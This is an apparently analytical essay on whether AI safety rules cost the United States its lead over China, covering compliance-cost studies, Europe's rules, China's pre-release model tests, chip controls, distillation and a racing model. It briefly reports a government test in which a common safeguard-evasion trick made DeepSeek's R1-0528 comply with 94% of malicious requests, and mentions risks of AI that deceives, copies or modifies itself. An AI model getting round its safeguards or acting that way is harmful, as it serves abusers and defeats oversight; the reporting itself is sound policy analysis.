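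A one-month delay is realistic. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models for cyber risks. If the review were compulsory, it could reduce the US lead over China by more than everything in Alexander's estimate combined.

How much a review slows a developer depends on what the developer can do in the meantime. If its engineers can start on the next model during a one-month review, every release comes out a month late, but the delays don't add up. If the next stage of research has to wait, they do, and two one-month waits a year would use up a one-year lead in six years. Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in research would hold up the next stage of research, so it would slow development more than an equally long review before release.

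Regulation might also slow a company's daily work without ever stopping it. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks he measured the wrong thing. He argues that safety work is never separate from the rest of a company, so it adds meetings, approvals and caution, and everyone tries fewer ideas. He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department but, in his view, slow the business by far more than 2.5%.

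If regulation slowed a company's research by a fraction f, the company would lose 12f months of its lead each year. It would lose nine days a year from a 2.5% slowdown and more than a month from a 10% slowdown. Over several years, this could do more damage than a single long review, and it would be harder to notice because work would never stop.

Krishnan has no measurement of the strain at Facebook, though, and he admits that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. He also writes that most proposed rules so far don't seem heavy enough to turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI". His stronger point is that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, so the burden of the first law may be a poor guide to the burden of later ones.

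### Why rules on users could cost more

Alexander divides the AI race into three layers: computing power, models and applications. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the model layer, where a few very rich companies work. Colorado's 2024 act was mainly about the application layer. It covered AI that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

The act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of such systems and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Alexander says schools, hospitals and businesses would have had to check whether their AI discriminated against anyone, tell people about it, and let them appeal its decisions.

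In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the likely result as "a constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy over small businesses and nonprofits". He thinks some of them would never use AI, some start-ups would fail early, and some markets would go to whichever company had the best lawyers. He believes that China, which can't yet match American computing power, hopes to win by putting AI into factories, schools and drones faster. If so, a rule that discourages American businesses from using AI would hurt the United States in adoption, where it is weakest.

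The number of organisations that have to comply also matters, because a rule that costs each AI user a little can cost the country more than one that costs a few developers a lot. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five frontier developers each spend $250 million a year on safety rules, which is 1% of a $25 billion training run. Their total would be $1.25 billion. If 500,000 organisations that use AI each spent $5,000 on an annual assessment, the total would be $2.5 billion, not counting the losses from organisations that gave up on AI to avoid the assessment.

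Colorado never tested Alexander's prediction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the governor signed a replacement for the act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. From 1 January 2027, organisations that use AI for important decisions must tell people so. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain it within 30 days. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

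*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls Colorado's 2024 act "never implemented", so there is no record of what it would have cost. The cost of the new law is not much clearer. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what businesses would pay. That complaint is fair, since a state that hasn't estimated the work involved can't know how long businesses need to do it.

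Rules like Colorado's also have benefits that Alexander hardly considers. Without them, a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may have no way to find out. The line between his layers is also less clear than he suggests. Strict limits on open-weight models, for example, would regulate models but also affect every small business that runs one.

### What economists found about earlier rules

The nearest thing to a large experiment is the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Three groups of economists have measured different parts of its cost.

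Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), they found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the months after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

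This effect is very large, but it mostly concerns small developers, many of whom earned too little from an app to make compliance worthwhile. A company with more than $500 million in revenue won't abandon its main product because it has to publish a safety framework. The result is a better guide to the effects of Colorado's old act than to those of SB 53, and it supports Alexander's view that rules for small organisations do more harm than rules for very large ones.

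Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investments in young companies in the European Union with those in the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. In the 2018 version of their study, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

AI companies depend on investors, who are clearly sensitive to new rules. However, the study covered only the first few months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest. Part of the gap could also come from money that moved to American start-ups, which would count twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. For frontier AI, the finding applies mainly to new entrants, because the largest American developers were still attracting heavy investment after SB 53 took effect.

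"Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production" (2024), by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng, is closer to AI because it is about data and computing. The researchers used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. They report that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing, and that firms behaved as if the law had made data 20% more expensive.

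A law that made one of AI's main inputs 20% more expensive would be a much heavier burden than Alexander's 2%. But the GDPR directly restricts the use of personal data, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers use as much data and computing power as they like. The finding would apply better to a limit on training, such as pacing, or to a privacy law that kept useful data out of AI models.

The fourth study is about employment law. French firms take on many additional duties when they reach 50 employees. In "The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that firms just below this threshold were less likely to innovate, and responded less when demand for their products rose, because growth would have taken them past it. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%.

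The loss was in small improvements. Firms close to the threshold still pursued radical inventions, presumably because a big success would be worth the extra regulation. That is reassuring about frontier AI, where a better model can earn billions of dollars. SB 53 also has thresholds. A developer might keep a model just under 10^26 operations to avoid the law, but few companies would turn down revenue to stay below the $500 million threshold.

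None of these studies covers rules that a handful of large companies follow mainly by writing documents, so they can't confirm or refute Alexander's 1% or 2%. They also don't support the claim that regulation generally helps. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that good rules often speed up innovation, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", two makers of electric cars. But a 2017 review that he cites found only that environmental rules usually had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Emission standards also gave buyers and manufacturers a reason to want electric cars. A duty to publish safety tests may create demand for better tests, but it creates much less demand for anything else new.

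### The cost of Europe's AI Act

Estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act differ mainly because people have multiplied the same cost figures by different quantities. In 2021, the European Commission published its own estimate with the first draft of the law. It expected a typical high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or lending decisions, to cost €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, which together come to between 5% and 9% of the system's cost.

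In the same year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. He relied on an estimate from a study for the Commission that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a system.

The researchers who did that study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no quality controls of their own. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of all AI. If a tenth of AI spending went to high-risk systems, and all of it bore the full 17%, the overall burden would be 1.7%. Mueller's figure is therefore much too high for the whole economy, though a small firm whose only product was high-risk could face costs of the size he feared.

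All these estimates predate ChatGPT, and they don't cover the rules for general-purpose models that legislators added later. Under those rules, developers of the most capable models must assess risks, test their models for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These requirements are heavier than SB 53's but similar in kind, so Alexander's method is probably a better guide to their cost than the Commission's. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models are limited to 3% of worldwide revenue. The 7% limit that Wooster mentions is for banned uses of AI.

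The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect the same day, but in May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. The most expensive part of the Act has therefore not taken effect, and all figures for its cost are forecasts.

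### Meta's 590,000 hours

Industry groups often cite 590,000 engineering hours, which is Meta's own figure for the work of complying with the Digital Markets Act. In its compliance report, published on 6 March 2024, Meta (2024) said that the work was spread over two years and involved more than 11,000 employees.

Wooster took the figure from a trade association's factsheet and described the work as "compliance documentation" and "paperwork". But Meta's report describes changes to its products. Its engineers built screens where people could choose whether to link their Facebook and Instagram accounts, a way for other messaging services to connect to WhatsApp, and tools for moving personal data elsewhere. Some users will have wanted these changes.

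Wooster's comparison with 355 full-time engineers working for a year is about right, but the work took two years, so it occupied about 178 engineers at a time, or roughly 0.2% of a workforce of about 80,000. The 11,000 employees are perhaps more worrying, because the law seems to have interrupted a great many people, which is the kind of friction Krishnan has in mind.

The figure is evidence that redesigning a product to satisfy a regulator can take a lot of work. It has little bearing on laws such as SB 53, which don't require developers to change their products. It would be more relevant to a law that required, for example, a reliable way to shut down every copy of a model.

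### Why Europe is behind

The industry's most familiar example is Europe itself, which regulates technology more than the United States does and has produced far fewer large technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024) that this is mostly a coincidence. She gives four other reasons:

- Europe's market is still divided by language and national law, so a company can't grow across the continent as easily as across the United States.
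- Its capital markets are shallow, and start-ups struggle to raise large sums.
- Bankruptcy is harsher and failure more shameful, which discourages people from taking risks.
- It attracts fewer talented immigrants.

The dates support her argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook were all founded by 2004 and dominated the internet long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. The AI Act became law in 2024, after American companies had taken the lead in large language models. European technology laws also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, though a European start-up has to deal with them from its first day.

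Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Private investors put about $4.5 billion into British AI companies in 2024 and $109 billion into American ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The United States has about five times as many people, so its companies received roughly five times as much per person. Light regulation of AI was evidently not enough to close the gap. But Britain kept the GDPR, so the comparison can't rule out European regulation in general as a cause.

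Good evidence also supports Bradford's point about talent. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. But they blame over-regulation for Europe's weakness in frontier technology, and say a lack of venture capital has made it worse.

Bradford is probably right that regulation is not the main cause, but she can't show that it has no effect, and studies of the GDPR suggest that it has some. Her first reason is also partly about regulation. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. A company selling across Europe may be able to cope with any one of these but struggle with the combination.

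This part of Europe's experience is the most relevant to the United States, where, according to Krishnan, state laws on discrimination, deepfakes, training data and chatbots all require different things. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar enough to avoid much of this problem. New York can also accept a report made under an equally strict federal law instead of one made under its own law.

### How rules could lengthen the lead

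Alexander thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules would slow the United States down at all relative to China. His main example is that a Chinese laboratory that stole the weights of the best American model would catch up at once, whatever the difference in computing power. SB 53 addresses this risk by requiring large developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish.

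A small reduction in the risk of theft could offset a light regulatory burden. A burden of 2% uses up about 0.9% of the lead, so the rules would make up for it if they lowered the chance of a theft that wiped out the whole lead by about 0.9 percentage points. A three-month delay would use up a quarter of a one-year lead, and the rules would have to lower that chance by 25 percentage points to make up for it, which no disclosure law is likely to do.

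Strange Loop Canon replies that developers already guard their weights, which are worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. SB 53 also sets no minimum standard of security, so a company could comply by honestly describing weak protection. The law could still help, because a careless company would have to describe its poor security in writing.

Predictable rules may also be better for developers than improvised ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the government had reversed the decision on Fable 5 by the start of July, but they think foreign customers'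 trust will be hard to regain. They add that a ban on foreigners could prevent many of an American laboratory's own engineers from using its models.

An order like this disrupts a company far more than anything in SB 53 does. A law specifying in advance which faults justify withdrawing a model, and how the developer can resume selling it, might have spared Anthropic's customers some of the disruption. But officials might have used their emergency powers anyway, and a government can block too many models even under a clear law.

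Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the United States is losing the public trust needed for AI adoption because it refuses to regulate. This is plausible for hospitals and schools, which have to answer to patients and parents. The evidence is thin for AI in general, because Americans have been using AI more while trusting it less.

Distrust might do more harm to the US lead by blocking data centres. New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on them on 4 June 2026. A safety law would help only if it satisfied the people who object to data centres, and many of them are worried about their electricity bills.

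## China's own AI rules and what sets its distance from the United States

China has been writing binding national AI rules since 2021, and its companies gained a good deal of ground on American ones in the same period. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thinks these two facts undermine the competitiveness argument, which usually compares a regulated United States with an unregulated China. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome" AI regulations for four years. How far China's experience applies to American rules depends on what the Chinese rules require and why Chinese companies gained ground.

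### What China regulates

China has no single AI law. The government has issued more than half a dozen narrower regulations, each about a particular problem.

| Subject | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2021 | Register the algorithm; protect children from addiction and workers from unfair treatment by algorithms |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 2022 | Label the content; keep out material harmful to children |
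| Generative AI | 2023 | Assess the service's safety and file the model with the government before offering it to the public |
| Labelling of AI content | In force since September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden ones in the file's data |

The 2023 measures have had by far the most effect. The government published them on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. They make the provider responsible for what its model produces. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can fine a provider, suspend its service or blacklist it.

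Sheehan writes that the early rules were mainly meant to stop AI from disrupting censorship. Over the past two years the government has also turned to job losses and psychological harm. A December 2025 draft on chatbots that imitate a human personality would have required companies to step in when a user became dependent on one or talked of suicide.

### The test before release

The details of the pre-release test are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. A company can run the test itself or hire someone to do it:

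1. It samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source.
2. It checks the training data as a whole. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% must be free of the 31 risks on TC260's list. Software helps check at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
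3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and should update them every month.
4. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model. People judge the answers, and at least 90% must be free of the listed risks. The company repeats this with a keyword search and with a classifier, a program that sorts text automatically.
5. It asks the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse 95% of them. It also asks at least 300 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.
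6. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign a report, which the company submits when it files the model.

Sheehan describes the 90% threshold as the share of "correct" answers. The quotation marks are warranted because the list of risks covers factual accuracy only for sensitive uses such as medicine. For most chatbots, the test therefore measures whether an answer is acceptable, and a false answer can pass. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the image of the state. Others include discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation.

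A model that refused to discuss anything awkward would do well in the fourth step but fail the fifth, because the questions it must be willing to answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Developers therefore have to teach their models acceptable answers on these subjects.

The test barely covers the dangers that worry Amodei. TC260 tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons. But none of these is among the 31 risks, so there is no pass mark for them, and a model could pass every step and still be very good at breaking into computers.

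The test also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a more powerful model and use it for its own research without submitting anything. If recursive self-improvement decides who wins, this exemption matters more than everything in the test, because the most important use of a new model would be internal research, which the rules don't cover.

At first, the test delayed releases. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for permission, and that others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. Getting permission then became easier. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the number of models filed by the end of 2025 at more than 700, or about 25 a month since the measures took effect, though many were presumably minor.

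Sheehan gives two reasons for the improvement. Regulators met AI companies often and came to understand the technology. They also left many details to technical standards, which companies help to write. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business all took part in drafting the TC260 document. Their involvement probably made the test more practical, and it let large companies shape a rule that their smaller competitors must follow.

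### What Sheehan infers

When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. Within two years, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had models that could compete with American ones and cost less to run. Sheehan concludes that regulation and competition "are not incompatible".

He says that regulation didn't cause China to catch up and that Washington shouldn't copy Beijing's approach. He thinks capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and that they also explain why American companies regained some of their advantage over the past year.

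Sheehan's example disproves the claim that a country can't regulate AI without falling behind. It doesn't show that regulation slowed China only slightly, because nobody knows how fast China would have advanced without it. If the gap with the United States narrowed by nine months, for example, talent, money and copying may have brought China 12 months closer while the rules set it back three. Or those forces may have brought it only nine months closer and the rules had no effect.

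The example may not apply to the United States for two other reasons. China was catching up, so its developers could learn from published American work while they waited for permission, which a leader could not do. The delays were worst in 2023, when China was so far behind that a few months hardly mattered.

The rules may also be lighter in practice than on paper. In 2025 China replaced the TC260 document with a national standard that includes more on keeping personal data and copyrighted works out of training. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers. If regulators don't enforce the most demanding rules, China's progress is weak evidence about the effects of heavy regulation.

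This does little to help opponents of the American proposals, because those proposals are far lighter than China's rules. Trump's June order asked only for voluntary testing, with a period of 30 days. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Trump cancelled its signing hours beforehand because he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the American lead. By then, Chinese companies had spent almost three years under a compulsory system more demanding than either version.

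Graylin and Rosenwasser go further than Sheehan and argue that China isn't in an all-out race. Their best evidence is that after Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. This shows that China will accept slower progress for something it values, in this case a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. But such an industry would help China in a longer race, so the episode is poor evidence that China would slow down for the sake of safety.

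### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap in the autumn of 2026 ranged from about three months to about seven. The lowest came from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only computer security.

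| Comparison | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and the best public closed models | Raschka, 3 December | About 3 months behind |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) and the best public closed models | Raschka, 3 December | About 6 months behind |
| Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | Epoch AI, 16 October | 6 to 7 months behind |
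| Chinese and American models overall | Anthropic, May | "At least several months" behind |
| Computing power, if Washington tightens its controls | A study cited by Anthropic, May | The US has about 11 times as much |
| Use of the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models | Graylin and Rosenwasser, July | About 61% is of Chinese open-weight models |

By Raschka's figures, the United States is about three months behind China in open-weight models, which supports Leavy's claim that China leads in them. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024. The 61% share on OpenRouter is too high as an estimate of China's share of the whole market, because the service attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

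The difference between three months and six or seven probably has several causes. A general index averages many tests, and when the best models all score near the maximum on some of them, the average understates how much the models differ. Hacking requires a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong, so a somewhat weaker model may do much worse. Epoch AI also published its figure seven weeks before Raschka did, and a single new release can change the gap by months.

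Epoch AI's figure is probably the more useful of the two for national security, because the best argument for caring about a short lead was about hacking.

Both figures leave out models that companies haven't released. A comparison of public models in April 2026, for example, would have missed Mythos Preview, the most important American advance of the spring. The gap between the best models that exist in each country is

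public gap + American holdback − Chinese holdback,

where a holdback is how far a country's best private models are ahead of its best public ones. If American companies were four months ahead of their own public models and Chinese companies one month ahead of theirs, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of six. These numbers are invented, because outsiders can't observe either holdback.

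Careful releases can therefore make the American lead look smaller than it is. If every American company tested its models for an extra month before release while continuing its research, the public gap would shrink by a month, even though neither country's best model had changed. An official who watched only public benchmarks might wrongly conclude that the tests had reduced the country's actual lead.

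### Chips and money

A shortage of computing power is the most likely reason that China is behind. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call it a main constraint and blame export controls. China can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chinese companies can use more advanced chips than China produces, though. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly trained their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. They could do so legally because the controls covered selling chips but not renting them.

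An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. The article relies on unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed or wants help from Beijing might exaggerate the damage.

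A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose Moonshot's new model is r months behind the American frontier on the day it comes out, and the next one arrives T months later. If the frontier keeps moving, Moonshot falls a month further behind every month until then, so its average lag is

r + T/2.

With r at three months and T at six, the average lag is six months. If T doubles to 12 months, the average lag rises to nine months and reaches 15 just before each release. This calculation assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was, which would be hard to achieve with fewer chips. It also covers only one company, and others may release models in between. Even so, an extra three months would be much longer than the few days that Alexander's estimate implied for light safety rules.

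Other Chinese companies were already short of chips in November. That month, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, attributes the delays to American export controls. She spoke on 27 November, eight days after the new rule took effect, so most of the shortage must have come from older restrictions.

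Critics think the controls have failed, because China caught up while they were in force. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the best American models. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei hadn't expected this from a Chinese laboratory for at least another six months. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls may even have helped China catch up, by forcing it to build cheaper models and give them away. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland review, also says that limits on chips and tighter financing have pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that these developers sometimes trade accuracy for speed.

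Anthropic replies that efficiency doesn't replace computing power, since developers need chips to find better methods. It also points out that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began.

The critics' inference has the same weakness as a strong reading of Sheehan's. China caught up under both its own regulations and American export controls, and no one knows how it would have done without one or the other. People who say that China's progress proves export controls useless should also accept that it proves Chinese regulation harmless. Many supporters of export controls make the opposite mistake by saying that the controls slowed China even though it caught up, but not allowing that its own rules might have slowed it too. The reports from Tencent and Moonshot are better evidence than China's overall progress, because they link specific shortages to specific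 delays.

Money matters partly because it buys chips. The largest cloud companies, most of them American, will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Chinese companies have less revenue and find it harder to raise capital. An American safety law would not change this gap in funding unless it deterred investors.

### Talent, copying and algorithms

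China's talent probably narrows its gap with the United States. Sheehan writes that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, calls the talent at Chinese laboratories world-class.

Copying also narrows China's distance from the United States, but how much is disputed. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese developers of distillation (training on American models' answers). According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of their report, the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy. ABC News reports that China's commerce ministry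 called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

Large models train on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a small part of the data. They could still be valuable, since a model learns more per word from a good model's worked answers than from an average web page. A token count isn't enough to support the agencies' claim about the "core".

If the agencies are right, however, an American slowdown would shrink the lead by less than opponents suppose. In the earlier formula for the lead, L − s + m, m is the time by which China slows down in response, and part of that slowdown could be involuntary. If a fraction c of China's progress comes from copying new American models, an American delay of s months would slow China by about c × s months without any agreement. With c at one third, a six-month delay would shorten the lead by four months. Nobody has measured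 c, and the effect would be weaker at first because Chinese laboratories could go on learning from existing American models for a while. But someone who says that China relies on copying American models can't also assume that it would keep its full speed if those models stopped improving.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute.

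This could help China, because a company that can reach the frontier with a fairly small training run doesn't need the most chips, and ideas cross borders more easily than hardware. It also weakens Alexander's estimate, which assumed training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Anthropic's argument that a shortage of chips slows the search for new methods.

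An outside estimate helps to show how large the advantage in chips ought to be. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A country with R times as much computing power could then match a rival's results sooner by

12 × log R / log 6 months,

if both used equally good methods. For a tenfold advantage this is about 15 months. The public gap is only three to seven months, so either Chinese developers have made up more than half of their disadvantage through copying, rented chips and their own ingenuity, or American companies are holding back a good deal. Both are probably true.

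Limited computing power best explains why China trails the United States in AI, while talent and copying have kept the gap from being wider. There is little sign that either country's domestic safety rules have affected the gap much so far. A US rule that limited research itself could change that.

### How China received the calls to slow down

Chinese officials quickly rejected the American proposals of September 2026, mostly because of the export controls in Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Three days later, the newspaper's article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to contain China and disagreed only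 about how.

That is unfair to Amodei's views on safety, but accurate in that he, like Trump's Treasury secretary and the Speaker of the House, said the United States should stay ahead of China.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested at a press conference in Shanghai that week that American developers might perceive risks that Chinese developers can't, because the Americans have so much more computing power (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Perhaps, he said, Chinese developers should speed up until "they could also feel the risks". He added that China had to balance development against risk.

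Xu's company sells AI chips, so he has much the same interest in fast development as Jensen Huang. But his view of Chinese models in 2026 is close to Amodei's view of 2023 models, that they were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also told the *Wall Street Journal* that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than people at Chinese ones do.

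The argument gets weaker as the gap between Chinese and American models closes. If Raschka is right, the best Chinese open-weight model in December was about as capable as the best public American models had been in early September, when American developers were already alarmed. Chinese developers could also study the published accounts of what went wrong at OpenAI without first building a system that failed in the same way.

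Some Chinese experts object to a slowdown whether or not it comes with export controls. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, not to hold the technology back. Many American opponents of pacing would agree with him on both points.

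China does have a safety debate, partly near the top of the government. The weekend Amodei's essay appeared, the minister of state security published an article about six main risks from AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one of them was a threat to the security of China's political regime. The minister also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. A government that fears for its survival has a strong reason to want to control AI, though its fears include citizens who use AI to criticise it.

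Safety practice in China lags well behind the debate about it. Anthropic says that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety, but that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting around safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Both sources have an interest in making Chinese AI look careless, but the result is plausible because China's pre-release test was designed mostly to catch other problems.

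China's rejection of Amodei's plan doesn't show how it would respond to a different one. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai correctly described an earlier Anthropic idea, a pause that would begin only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on each other. The analysis noted that such a pause would need both the United States and China.

Amodei's September plan also calls for cooperation with China but keeps the export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. Under Amodei's plan, a Chinese company that agreed to slow down would also be agreeing to stay behind American companies, and the two governments' recent talks on AI have not resolved that objection.

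## Does racing or slowing down make the leading country safer?

A rule that slowed American developers would not necessarily make the United States less safe. A hostile government might get very powerful AI first, or an AI built anywhere, possibly in America, might cause a disaster that harms everyone. Racing reduces the first danger but usually increases the second. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how close the rival is and how much each country fears the other winning.

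### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced this trade-off to a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

c − s,

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

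A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them, ranging from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and if it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

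Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster likelier.

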